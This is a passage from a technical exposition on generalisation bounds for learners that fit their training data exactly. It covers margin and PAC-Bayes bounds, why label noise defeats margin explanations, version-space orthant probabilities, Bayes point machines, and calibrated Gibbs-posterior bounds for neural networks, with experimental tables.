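The margin affects the gap through g. Let each input's feature vector be the gradient of the initial network's output with respect to the weights. If some linear classifier separates the training data in these features with margin γ, then g is at most about ln(T)/γ. With T proportional to n, the gap is of order ln²(n)/(γ²n), which is the same dependence on γ²n as for kernel machines, up to logarithms.

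The theorem holds for networks with one wide hidden layer, fixed output weights and a smooth activation function, which excludes the rectifier. It also requires ρ to be at most 1/(ηT²), where η is the step size. For T = 10,000 and η = 0.1, this limit is 10⁻⁷, which makes the method almost identical to plain gradient descent. The conditions also allow ρ = 0, so the guarantee covers plain gradient descent too and is not a reason to prefer sharpness-aware training.

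## The objection from noisy labels

The margin bounds for kernel machines, votes and networks become small only if the margin stays reasonably large as the training set grows. Noisy labels prevent this. Labels are noisy when the input does not fully determine them, for example because annotators sometimes make mistakes. The Bayes risk, the lowest error that any classifier can reach, is then above zero. An interpolating learner fits the wrong labels along with the right ones. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) argue in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that margin bounds cannot explain why such learners still predict well.

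### A bound cannot fall below the Bayes risk

No classifier has a true error below the Bayes risk R*, so any valid upper bound on true error must be at least R*. A learner that makes training errors can meet this requirement with a complexity term that shrinks to zero, because its training error settles near its true error. An interpolating learner has zero training error, so its complexity term must be at least R*, however many examples there are. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, writes that any uniform convergence bound for such a learner must "stall" at the Bayes risk.

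The PAC-Bayes theorem turns this into a condition on the KL divergence. The error of a Gibbs classifier averages the errors of many classifiers, each at least R*, so e(Q) ≥ R*. With probability at least 1−δ, every posterior with zero training error therefore satisfies

KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ≥ n ln( 1/(1−R*) ).

At a Bayes risk of 10%, the divergence must be at least about 0.105 nats per example. That is 1,045 nats for 10,000 examples and about 105,000 for a million. With clean labels, the divergence can stay fixed while n grows, which produces the 1/n rate.

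### Why margins must shrink

The same step limits the margin. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and that a linear classifier has margin at least γ on every training point. The tight bound of Larsen and Schalburg then gives, for some constant c,

R* ≤ e(w) ≤ c [ ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

Once n exceeds 2c ln(e/δ)/R*, the last term is at most R*/2, which leaves

ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) ≥ R*/(2c).

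The left side falls towards zero as γ²n grows beyond 1, so γ²n cannot exceed a constant that depends only on R* and c. For small R*, this constant is of order ln(1/R*)/R*. The margin must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√n.

Hanneke and Kontorovich's theorem removes the logarithm for the classifier with the largest margin. For large n and inputs of length at most 1, it gives γ²n ≤ 648/R*, up to a correction that vanishes as n grows. The same bound holds for every linear classifier without an offset, since none has a larger margin.

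The PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian posterior gives much lower limits on γ²n. The posterior misclassifies at most 0.135% of the training points and has a KL divergence of about 4.5/γ². The posterior's true error is at least R*. For R* = 10%, the divergence must therefore be at least about n·kl(0.00135‖0.1) ≈ 0.098n, so γ²n can be at most about 46. The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels with δ = 0.05.

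| Bayes risk | Largest γ²n | Largest margin, n = 10,000 | Largest margin, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 750 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 10% | 46 | 0.068 | 0.0068 |
| 40% | 9 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |

For any kernel fixed in advance, with probability 95%, no linear classifier can fit every label with a margin above these values.

Apart from minor terms, the margin bound depends on γ and n only through γ²n. With clean labels and a fixed margin, γ²n grows in proportion to n and the bound falls. With noisy labels γ²n has a ceiling, so extra data cannot push the bound below its value at that ceiling, which is at least R*. If the margin shrinks faster than 1/√n, the bound rises as n grows. Some learners, such as the very narrow kernel that only memorises its data, do have a margin of 1/√n, whether the labels are clean or noisy.

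### Norms that grow almost exponentially

Smooth kernels do much worse than 1/√n when the input dimension is fixed. Belkin and colleagues study the Gaussian kernel with a fixed width, inputs from a bounded region of d-dimensional space, and labels that are random on a set of inputs with positive probability. They consider functions h that classify every training point correctly with y_i h(x_i) > t for some fixed t > 0. Without such a condition, one could make the norm as small as one likes by rescaling h. With high probability, every such h satisfies

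‖h‖ > A exp( B n^(1/d) ),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on t. The result does not depend on the algorithm or the loss function that produced h.

The proof shows that a ball of functions with norm below R contains no such h unless R is very large.

1. Measure errors by the hinge loss max(0, t − y f(x)), which is zero when the score is at least t on the correct side. If h scores above t on every training point, its average training loss is zero.
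2. The expected loss on fresh examples cannot be zero, because f must pay for one label or the other wherever both occur. If noise flips every label with probability η < 1/2, the expected loss of any f is at least 2ηt.
3. The fat-shattering dimension of a set of functions at scale ε is the largest number of inputs on which the functions can pass above or below chosen thresholds, by at least ε, in every combination. If it is V for the ball, then the training and expected losses differ by at most C₁ε + C₂√(V/n) for every function in the ball, with high probability. A small fixed ε then forces V to be at least proportional to n.
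4. For the Gaussian kernel, V grows no faster than (ln(R/ε))^d. Setting this at least proportional to n and solving for R gives the theorem.

Belkin and colleagues state the theorem for functions that score above t on a fixed share of the training points, but their proof sets the training loss to zero, which requires a score above t at every point. Functions that fit the data exactly meet this requirement for any t below 1.

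The theorem implies that the margin of an exact fit, 1/‖f‖, becomes exponentially small, so the main term of the margin bound, 9‖f‖²/n, grows without limit. Most other bounds for kernel methods have the form C₁ + C₂‖f‖^α/n^β and also diverge. Belkin and colleagues set aside the few bounds that depend only on the logarithm of the norm, because these contain an accuracy parameter that must be above zero and so don't cover exact fits.

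The exponential growth is asymptotic, and in high dimension it appears only at very large sample sizes. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, n^(1/d) is only 1.014 at 60,000 examples. The simpler limit on γ²n implies that the norm grows at least like √n. If A and B were both 1, the exponential bound in 50 dimensions would overtake √n only beyond 10^100 examples. The actual constants are unknown, but at realistic sample sizes in high dimension the simpler limit may be stronger.

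### Experiments with added noise

Belkin and colleagues tested whether these learners predict well under noise, using kernel machines with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x−x′‖/s), is not smooth, and the theorem does not cover it. For each training set, they trained one classifier iteratively until it reached zero classification error and computed another, the exact fit, by solving the linear system directly. To add noise, they replaced a fraction q of the labels with labels drawn at random from all classes. Some of these are correct by chance, so with two classes the flip rate is q/2.

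In the first synthetic problem, inputs have 50 coordinates. The first is normal with mean 0 for one class and mean 10 for the other, and the rest carry no information. A linear boundary separates the classes almost perfectly. On clean labels, the classifier that stopped at zero classification error had a small norm, while the one that fit the labels exactly had a larger norm and performed just as well. Adding 1% label noise raised the norms by more than an order of magnitude, yet both classifiers had a test error of about 1%. Belkin and colleagues call this the Bayes-optimal level, although their formula gives 0.5% if they drew the replacement labels at random. With 10% noise, both classifiers were slightly worse than optimal.

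In the second problem, the two normal distributions are only two standard deviations apart, so the Bayes risk is 15.9% even without added noise. Adding noise hardly changed the norm, which was already large. The exact fit stayed within 5% of the best possible accuracy, with or without added noise.

Real data showed the same contrast. The best classifiers err on fewer than 0.3% of MNIST digits, so MNIST labels are nearly deterministic. On TIMIT, where the task is to identify sounds in speech recordings, the best error is over 30%. Adding 1% label noise increased the norm considerably on MNIST, while adding 10% changed it little on TIMIT. On both datasets, test error rose about as much as it would for an optimal classifier.

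The next table gives test errors on MNIST for exact fits and for the nearest-neighbour rule. Each cell shows the error without added noise, then with 10% noise.

| Method | 500 examples | 3,000 examples | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 9.35% / 20.98% | 4.10% / 14.00% | 2.07% / 12.16% |
| Laplacian kernel | 11.27% / 21.08% | 4.94% / 13.85% | 2.39% / 11.41% |
| Nearest neighbour | 14.55% / 28.90% | 7.71% / 22.78% | 4.60% / 21.21% |

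With ten classes, 10% random labels put the Bayes risk at about 9% or slightly more. The test labels are noisy too, so even a classifier trained on clean data makes more errors on them. The Gaussian kernel fitted exactly to clean data had an error of 2.07% on clean test labels and would have an error of about 10.9% on the noisy ones. When it was fitted exactly to noisy labels, its error was 12.16%, so fitting the noise added about 1.3 percentage points. Fitting the noise added about 0.3 points for the Laplacian kernel and about 8 for the nearest-neighbour rule.

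Belkin and colleagues corrupted up to 80% of the labels in the second synthetic problem and in MNIST. The exact fits still had error close to the Bayes risk and did better than chance. On the second synthetic problem, the Bayes risk at 80% corruption is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15.9% ≈ 43%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two kernels also differed greatly in how easily they fitted random labels. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes through the data to fit the original labels and 873 to fit random ones, while the Laplacian kernel needed 4 and 7. Yet their test errors were similar, with and without noise, which suggests that the Gaussian kernel's huge norms do not determine how well it predicts. The evidence on norms is less exact than that on test error, because the linear systems behind the exact fits are numerically unstable. Belkin and colleagues say the reported norms should count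 only as lower limits on the true ones.

### Little room for loose constants

The argument that a bound cannot fall below R* still allows a useful bound above R*, which for two balanced classes must also be below 50%. Belkin calculates that if the flip rate is η and the input otherwise determines the labels, the complexity term must be correct to within a factor of 1/(2η). That factor is 50 at a flip rate of 1%, 5 at 10% and 1.25 at 40%, which corresponds to 80% random labels.

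Even a loose bound could therefore be informative at a flip rate of 1%, but at high noise a bound must be nearly tight to be informative. The usual step from a Gibbs classifier to its majority vote doubles the bound, and since the Gibbs error is at least the Bayes risk R*, the doubled bound is at least 2R*. For any posterior and any number of examples, it is therefore at least 20% when the Bayes risk is 10%, and no better than guessing when the Bayes risk is 25% or more. Belkin knows of no general bound with constants tight enough for the high-noise experiments, and argues that it is hard to see how one could exist, because its complexity term would have to reflect the noise level.

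That last point is weaker for bounds that depend on the labels, because the norm of an exact fit and the KL divergence both rise with the noise. But they must rise by the right amount, and the margin bound for the narrow kernel above is about 900% at any noise level.

### Learners that provably survive fitting noise

The experiments alone can't rule out that the good performance is an accident of the data sets, but proofs rule this out for several learners. The oldest example is the nearest-neighbour rule. It has zero training error as long as no two training inputs coincide, and as n grows its expected error approaches a limit of at most 2R*(1−R*), where R* is the minimum possible error. For R* = 10%, this bound is 18%.

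Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved that a weighted version of the rule reaches the Bayes risk itself. To classify x, it takes the k nearest training points and averages their labels (0 or 1) with weights proportional to

‖x − x_i‖^(−a), where 0 < a < d/2.

The classifier predicts 1 if the weighted average of the neighbours' labels is above 1/2. A training point's weight goes to infinity as x approaches it, so the classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. A short distance away, the other neighbours together outweigh a wrong label. The condition a < d/2 keeps the variance of the weights finite, so typically no single neighbour dominates the average.

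Their guarantee assumes that inputs are uniform on a well-behaved region, that the probability of label 1 varies smoothly with x, and that only a limited share of the region has a label probability close to 1/2. If k grows at a suitable rate, the probability that the rule disagrees with the best classifier on a fresh input goes to zero, but this can be slow in high dimension. With ten dimensions and moderate values for the other assumptions (label probabilities change at most linearly with distance, and the share of the region where they are within t of 1/2 is proportional to t), the bound falls like n^(−1/13), so halving it takes 8,192 times as many examples.

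A small region where the prediction is wrong remains around each wrongly labelled training point. If every input has some chance of a wrong label, these regions come arbitrarily close to every input as n grows, while their total probability goes to zero. This is a possible explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier mislabels because of a tiny, deliberate change.

Neighbour rules do not maximise a margin, but Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved a similar result for a learner that does. They consider two clouds of points in p dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, one for each clean label. An adversary may corrupt up to a small fraction η of the labels. With high probability, the data are still linearly separable and the maximum-margin classifier has a true error of at most

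η + exp( −c‖μ‖⁴/p ),

for a constant c. The dimension p must be at least a large constant times both ‖μ‖²n and n² ln(n/δ), and ‖μ‖² at least a large constant times ln(n/δ).

The proof follows gradient descent on the exponential loss Σ exp(−y_i⟨w, x_i⟩), which converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier. In such high dimension the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so each update affects the examples almost independently. Their losses stay within a constant factor of one another throughout training, which prevents the few mislabelled points from dominating. The clean majority steadily moves w towards μ, and the many irrelevant dimensions let w fit the wrong labels.

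The final w need not point close to μ, since the proof guarantees only that the cosine of the angle between them is at least of order ‖μ‖/√p, which may be small. Predictions can still be accurate because many weak clues add up. Chatterji and Long compare this to 100 independent experts who are each right 75% of the time. Their majority vote is still more than 95% accurate if 25 of them reverse their votes.

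The margin bound is vacuous in this setting. For a unit vector w, the smallest training margin is at most the average margin, which is at most the length of the average of the vectors y_i x_i. These vectors are nearly orthogonal and have length about √p, so their average has length about √(p/n), plus a contribution from μ that the condition on p keeps small. Dividing by the length of the inputs gives a normalised margin of about 1/√n, the same as for a kernel that only memorises. The margin bound is therefore again about 900%, while the true error can be close to η.

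The calculation gives practically the same margin if every label is clean, so the margin bound fails in this model because the dimension is so high, with or without noise. The example shows that a large-margin guarantee is not necessary for good prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The theorem also assumes a great deal about the data, while a margin bound holds for any distribution. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the n² ln(n/δ) term in the theorem's dimension requirement is already about 76,000, before multiplying by the large constant. In simulations with 100 examples and 10% noise, Chatterji and Long used at most 3,000 dimensions. The test error fell at first as they added dimensions, then rose slowly because the extra dimensions carried no information about the label.

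### When labels are nearly clean

A defender of margin bounds can reply that many benchmark tasks have little label noise. Belkin accepts that data-dependent bounds can be informative for interpolating learners if the Bayes risk is small. With 60,000 examples, a Bayes risk of 0.3% on MNIST would still allow margins up to about 0.23. A margin of 0.23 would give a bound well below 1%, though the learner must still achieve such a margin.

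Belkin and colleagues anticipated this reply, which is why they added noise to clean data sets. The same learners still worked when their margins could no longer explain why. If a kernel machine predicts well on noisy MNIST for some reason other than its margin, that reason probably also applies on clean MNIST. This is a strong argument against using margins to explain good performance, but a weaker one against using them to certify it, since a valid bound of 2% on clean data holds whatever the reason for the learner's success.

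Clean labels alone are also not enough for the reply to hold. When the labels are a deterministic function of the input, that function jumps from −1 to +1 at the class boundary. Every function in the space of a smooth kernel is continuous, so the labelling function lies outside that space, and Belkin and colleagues point out that the norm of the exact fit still grows without limit. They leave open how fast it grows, which matters because the main term 9‖f‖²/n goes to zero as long as ‖f‖² grows more slowly than n.

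A gap between the classes helps the maximum-margin classifier. If the two classes occupy closed, bounded regions that do not touch, some function in the Gaussian kernel's space is at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other. Its norm is finite and does not depend on n, so the maximum margin stays above a fixed positive value. This argument does not bound the norm of the exact fit, because the exact fit must equal ±1 at every training point. This agrees with the first synthetic experiment, where the exact fit to clean labels had the larger norm.

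Without a gap between the classes, the smallest margin can be close to zero even when every label is clean. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly on a circle of radius 1 and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. A line through the centre separates the classes perfectly, but some training points lie very close to it. With n = 10,000 examples, the largest margin that any such line achieves is about π/n ≈ 0.0003. This makes γ²n about 0.001, so the bound based on the smallest margin is far above 1 and therefore vacuous.

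A PAC-Bayes bound that tolerates a few small margins still works in this example. With the threshold of the Gaussian posterior at μ = 10, the Gibbs classifier misclassifies about 2.5% of the training points and has a KL divergence of 53 nats. The theorem bounds the Gibbs classifier's true error at 4.7% and the separating line's at 9.4%. The learner fits every label, but the bound relies on its typical margins and counts the few small ones as if they were errors. This approach is much less effective under random label noise, because the mislabelled points are spread among the correctly labelled ones and their number grows in proportion to n.

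## Bounding all consistent classifiers instead of one margin

A margin bound depends on the distance from one classifier's boundary to the nearest training points, and a few awkward or mislabelled points can make that distance tiny. The PAC-Bayes theorem also allows a posterior that covers the whole version space V, with a KL divergence of ln(1/P(V)). A large margin guarantees that the prior probability P(V) is not too small, but P(V) can also be reasonably large when every consistent classifier has a tiny margin. Bernstein and colleagues worked out this approach for kernel machines.

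### The probability of getting every sign right

Their prior is a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel, so the scores f(x_1), …, f(x_n) of a random function at the training inputs are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix K. The function fits the training set when all n scores have the right signs. The vectors with a given pattern of signs form an orthant, the n-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant, and P(V) is the orthant probability

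P_Y = P( sign f(x_i) = y_i for every i ).

A function's values at inputs outside the training set add nothing to the KL divergence. Bernstein's 2023 thesis, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, shows this with a chain rule. The divergence between two distributions over functions is the divergence between their distributions over training scores, plus the average divergence between their distributions over the remaining values given those scores. Once the training scores are fixed, the prior and posterior have the same distribution over the remaining values, so the second term is zero and the total is ln(1/P_Y).

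If K is the identity matrix, the signs are independent coin flips, which gives the uninformative case from before: a divergence of n ln 2 and a bound just above 50%. Similarity between inputs changes this. Two inputs with similarity ρ both get positive scores with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 0.43 at ρ = 0.9, compared with 0.25 for unrelated inputs. Giving the two inputs the same label therefore costs 0.85 nats instead of 1.39. Giving them opposite labels costs 2.63 nats, because the probability of that pattern is only 0.07.

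These reductions add up over a training set. The earlier example of an exact fit's margin used a kernel with two classes of 5,000 examples and a similarity of 0.01 between inputs of the same class. Each score is 0.1 times a normal variable shared by the class, plus independent noise. Given the shared variable, the 5,000 signs in a class are independent, so a one-dimensional integral gives the orthant probability. Its negative log is about 309 nats per class, or 618 in total, which gives a 6.1% bound on the Gibbs classifier's error at δ = 0.05. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's margin construction gives 887 nats for the same data. In this symmetric example the exact fit agrees with the majority vote on fresh inputs, so twice the Gibbs bound covers its error. That guarantee is 12%, compared with 18% from the margin construction.

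The difference is much larger when the data contain two nearly identical inputs with opposite labels. In this example, we add two such inputs with a similarity of 0.999, both unrelated to the rest of the data. Any linear classifier that scores at least 1 on the correct side for both needs a squared norm of at least 2/(1 − 0.999) = 2,000 for this pair alone. The largest possible margin drops from 0.071 to 0.021, and the bound based on the smallest margin rises from 18% to about 72%, even when the threshold of the Gaussian posterior is chosen to minimize it. The orthant probability falls by a factor of 140, which adds 4.9 nats to its negative logarithm, and the Gibbs bound stays at 6.1%. A margin bound that counts the pair as training errors would also remain useful, but the orthant probability doesn't require choosing which points to count as errors.

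Bernstein and colleagues give a formula that relates the two approaches. Let f_s be the minimum-norm function that passes through the scores s at the training inputs. Then

ln(1/P_Y) = ½ ln( (2π)^n det K ) − ln ∫ exp( −½‖f_s‖² ) ds,

where the integral runs over all score vectors with the right signs. The margin depends on the smallest norm among functions that score at least 1 on every training point. The orthant probability includes every way of fitting the signs, and gives more weight to functions with smaller norms.

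### The centre of the version space

The bound so far covers a random member of the version space. To get a single classifier, Bernstein and colleagues use the Bayes point machine, an older idea that approximates the majority vote with one classifier.

1. Draw training scores s from the normal distribution with covariance K, and keep them only if all the signs are right.
2. At a new input x, predict the sign of K_xX K⁻¹ s plus normal noise with mean zero.

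The majority vote averages the signs of these predictions. Averaging the scores first and taking the sign afterwards gives a simpler rule, because the noise averages out. What remains is

f(x) = K_xX K⁻¹ s̄,

where s̄ is the average of the accepted score vectors. The centre of mass of all consistent functions is therefore itself a minimum-norm interpolant. It passes through the scores s̄ instead of ±1.

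This removes the arbitrary choice of ±1 as targets. An isolated training point has an average score of magnitude 0.80. For two inputs with similarity 0.9, each average score has magnitude 0.89 if their labels are equal and 0.28 if they are opposite. For the oppositely labelled pair with similarity 0.999, the magnitude is 0.028, so the function barely needs to change between the two inputs. Bernstein and colleagues compare this relabelling to self-distillation, where a second network is trained on the predictions of a first, which often improves accuracy.

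The centre of mass can disagree with the majority vote, so the factor-two lemma does not cover it, and a result from convex geometry replaces the lemma. Grünbaum showed in 1960 that if a plane cuts a convex body, the side containing the centre of mass holds at least 1/e ≈ 37% of the volume. Caplin and Nalebuff extended this to densities whose logarithm is concave, called log-concave densities. Normal densities are log-concave and remain so when restricted to an orthant. The constant 1/e cannot be improved in general, because an exponential random variable exceeds its mean with probability exactly 1/e.

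For a fixed input, the functions that predict +1 and those that predict −1 lie on opposite sides of a plane through the origin. If the centre of mass misclassifies an example, then at least 37% of the version space does too. Averaging over examples, the centre errs at most e ≈ 2.72 times as often as the Gibbs classifier. Combined with an older form of the PAC-Bayes theorem, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

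error of the centre ≤ 2.72 · [ 1 − exp( −( ln(1/P_Y) + ln(2n/δ) ) / (n−1) ) ].

The larger factor means the KL divergence must be smaller for the guarantee to be useful. With 10,000 examples, a bound below 50% requires a divergence below about 6,900 nats for the Gibbs classifier, 2,900 for the majority vote and 2,000 for the centre of mass.

### The price of a formula

Computing s̄ means integrating over an n-dimensional orthant, which Bernstein and colleagues consider intractable. They therefore also analyse a simpler posterior, in which the training scores are independent, have variance det(K)^(1/n) and must have the right signs. All average scores then have the same magnitude, so the centre of mass makes the same predictions as the ordinary exact fit of ±1 labels. Its KL divergence has a closed form:

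C = n(ln 2 − ½) + det(K)^(1/n) · [ (½ − 1/π) tr K⁻¹ + (1/π) YᵀK⁻¹Y ].

For the identity matrix, C is n ln 2, as before. In general C is larger than ln(1/P_Y), because the conditioned prior has the smallest KL divergence from the prior of any posterior on the version space. For two inputs with similarity 0.9, C is 1.37 nats for equal labels and 4.0 for opposite ones, while the exact values of ln(1/P_Y) are 0.85 and 2.63.

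The closed form has a floor that makes it useless as a guarantee for the exact fit. The arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of K⁻¹ is at least their geometric mean, so det(K)^(1/n) · tr K⁻¹ is at least n. The last term of C is positive, and therefore

C > n(ln 2 − 1/π) ≈ 0.375 n

for every kernel and every set of labels. The bound on the Gibbs classifier can never fall below 31%, and the bound on the exact fit never below 85%, however easy the data are. For the two-class kernel above, Langford and Shawe-Taylor's bound certifies the same exact fit at 18%. The orthant probability gives the better guarantee when one can compute it, but its closed-form substitute is worse than the margin bound on easy data.

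### Odd and even digits

Bernstein and colleagues tested the theory by classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. They used the kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide rectifier network, with inputs scaled to equal length, and the simpler posterior. The bound on the Gibbs classifier was non-vacuous. The bound on the exact fit, 2.72 times as large, was vacuous but still nearly ten times smaller than a classical bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random signs. The classical bound is 4√(YᵀK⁻¹Y/n) plus a smaller term, which they left out, making the classical bound lower.

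Bernstein and colleagues drew 100,000 functions from the posterior and compared their majority vote with the exact fit. The two had almost the same test error, and both did much better than a single random draw. The lemmas allow the vote to have up to twice the error of the Gibbs classifier, and the centre of mass up to 2.72 times, but both had lower error than the Gibbs classifier in the experiment.

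Part of the reason is that the voters disagree with one another. Suppose that each voter outputs +1 or −1, and let α be the square of the average vote, averaged over inputs. An inequality that Lacasse and colleagues proved in 2007 says that

e(vote) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2e(Q))²/α.

If the Gibbs classifier errs 40% of the time and α = 0.05, then the vote errs at most 20% of the time. Adding the fraction of inputs on which the centre of mass and the vote disagree gives a bound on the centre of mass's error. Bernstein and colleagues left numerical bounds of this kind to future work. They note that choosing a kernel by maximising P_Y, a common practice in Bayesian statistics, minimises a loose bound on the deployed classifier's error. Seeger had described this problem in 2003.

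The result also bears on neural networks. In Farhang and colleagues' model, typical infinitely wide networks with a large normalised margin predict like the minimum-norm interpolant, which closely matches the vote of all consistent functions. In this account, a large margin helps because it brings the learner close to the centre of the version space.

Bernstein and colleagues checked this with rectifier networks of seven layers and 1,000 units per layer. They trained 501 networks to fit small random scores whose signs matched the labels, and one network to fit the labels multiplied by 100. The single network's test error closely matched both that of the 501 networks' vote and that of the matching kernel machine. The experiment covered only one task and one architecture. The theorem covers networks only in the limit of infinite width and margin, where the 85% floor still applies to it.

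### The KL divergence as an area

For a finite network, no formula gives the prior probability of the version space. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, showed how to obtain the KL divergence from training errors. They study the Gibbs posterior, which weights each classifier h by its average training loss L̂(h):

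G_β(h) = P(h) exp( −β L̂(h) ) / Z_β.

Here Z_β makes the probabilities sum to one, and β is called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. At β = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on classifiers with the lowest training loss.

Let L̂_t be the average training loss of a classifier drawn from G_t. Differentiating −ln Z_β with respect to β gives exactly L̂_β, so −ln Z_β is the integral of L̂_t from 0 to β. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence yields

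KL(G_β‖P) = ∫₀^β ( L̂_t − L̂_β ) dt.

On a plot of training loss against inverse temperature β, the divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the loss. If the loss is the classification error, then as β goes to infinity, the Gibbs posterior becomes the prior conditioned on V, and the area becomes ln(1/P(V)).

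Under the identity kernel's prior, each label is right or wrong with equal probability. At inverse temperature t, each label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(t/n)), and the area under this curve is n ln 2, which matches the value found above. The expected training error is still 27% at t = n. When the labels suit the prior, the training error drops at much smaller t and the area is smaller.

Suppose that one draws a classifier from G_β and finds that its training loss is zero. If A is the full area under the curve up to β, its true loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

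2( A + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The factor of two can be removed by solving the binary KL inequality exactly. At a large β, the training error is near zero for both true and random labels, but the area can still distinguish them because it depends on how hard the data were to fit at higher temperatures.

Earlier bounds for Gibbs posteriors grew like β/n or √(β/n) and took the same value for true and random labels. Harel and colleagues derived a bound that holds throughout training. If a random process starts from the prior and has G_β as its stationary distribution, its distribution can only move closer to G_β over time, so its KL divergence from the prior is at most β times the prior's average loss. When that loss is ½, the bound for a learner with zero training error is useful only if β is below about 1.4n. Maurer and colleagues replace the limit on the KL divergence with a weighted average of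 that limit and the area A. The weight on A rises towards one as the process converges.

### Calibration with random labels

Nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior of a large network, so Maurer and colleagues approximate it with Langevin methods, which add random noise to each step of gradient descent. They train at nine values of β from 0 to 64,000 and estimate the area under the loss curve with rectangles, each as tall as the loss at its left edge. The loss never rises as β increases, so the rectangles overestimate the area, and the bound still holds if the samples are accurate.

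The accuracy of the samples is the weak point. For Maurer and colleagues' smallest network, which has 392,500 weights, the known convergence theorems would require a step size of around 10⁻⁷. The researchers used step sizes of 0.005 and 0.01, and they correct for the resulting errors in three steps.

1. Repeat the whole procedure with random training labels, which gives a second area Ā.
2. The true error on random labels in two classes is ½. Find the smallest factor r for which the bound computed from rĀ is at least 50% at every temperature.
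3. Use rA in place of A in the bound for the true labels.

The correction assumes that inaccurate sampling distorts both areas by the same factor. Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument for this in Bayesian linear regression at low temperature but do not prove it for networks. Any valid bound must be at least 50% on random labels, so the PAC-Bayes theorem implies that the true KL divergence for random labels is at least rĀ at the temperature that determines r. But a guarantee for the true labels needs it to be at most rĀ, which holds only if the theorem is tight on random labels. The calibrated number is therefore an estimate of the test error and could be too low.

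In practice, the estimates were always above the test error. The table gives results at β = 64,000 for networks trained on 8,000 examples. The MNIST task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the CIFAR-10 task is to separate animals from vehicles. LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Data and network | Calibration factor r | Test error | Calibrated bound |
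|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | 0.77 | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers | 0.26 | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 hidden layers | 0.89 | 17.2% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 hidden layers | 0.24 | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 9.0% | 20.3% |

LeNet-5 has the most impressive bound, but that bound also depends most on the calibration. If the network had no training errors, removing its factor of 0.08 would raise the bound from 3.8% to about 37%. For the MNIST network with two hidden layers, removing the factor would raise the bound only from 8.6% to 11%. The factors for the networks with two hidden layers are stable across ten random seeds, at 0.75 ± 0.02 on MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 on CIFAR-10. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it does not test the assumption behind it.

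With random labels, the networks in the first and fourth rows reached a training error of about 10% or less while the bound stayed above 50%. A fully connected network and VGG-16 showed the same pattern on SVHN photographs of house numbers, with calibration factors of 0.14 and 0.17. The curves also support the claim that a network's behavior at high temperatures already indicates how well it will predict. On MNIST with true labels, the training error of the network with two hidden layers fell from 50% to 17% at β = 500 and to 10% at β = 1,000. On each data set, the bound at β = 1,000 ranked the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000.

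On the full ten-class MNIST task, Maurer and colleagues obtained bounds of 24.7% for a fully connected network and 20.3% for a convolutional one, with test errors of 3.4% and 1.8%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had trained networks of the same design to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound with a data-independent prior, and their best bounds were 31.6% and 21.7%. The newer method works with standard training, but its bounds rely on approximate samples, so the two guarantees are not equally strong. Maurer and colleagues describe the tightness of the calibrated bounds as "a purely experimental finding".

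### Marginal likelihood and learning curves

Bayesian statisticians know P(V) as the marginal likelihood. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, explain why it should track the test error closely. Suppose that a learner samples from the prior conditioned on the current version space, and let ε_i be the share of the version space after i examples that mislabels the next example. That example removes exactly this share, so P(V) shrinks by the factor 1 − ε_i. After n examples,

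ln(1/P(V)) = Σ ln( 1/(1 − ε_i) ),

with i running from 0 to n − 1. The average of ε_i over training sets is the expected true error of the Gibbs classifier after i examples. The KL divergence therefore adds up the errors that the learner makes on its way through the training set.

In experiments, the test errors of deep networks often follow a power law b·n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. The sum then grows like b·n^(1−a)/(1−a), and dividing by n gives the bound:

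bound ≈ (true error)/(1 − a).

For a = 0.5, the bound is about twice the true error. The factor of two requires the ε_i to vary little compared with their mean. Otherwise, the bound still has the right exponent but a larger constant, as long as the ε_i stay below some fixed number less than 1. No margin bound has a comparable result, because the margin is not tied to the learner's learning curve.

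Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets, each reduced to two classes. With 10,000 training examples, the bound rose with the share of corrupted labels much as the test error did, and it ranked the data sets correctly. The exponents of the learning curves depended mainly on the data set, and those of the bound correlated well with them. The bound also predicted that average pooling would beat max pooling on one task, and that both would beat no pooling. (Pooling merges the outputs of neighbouring units.)

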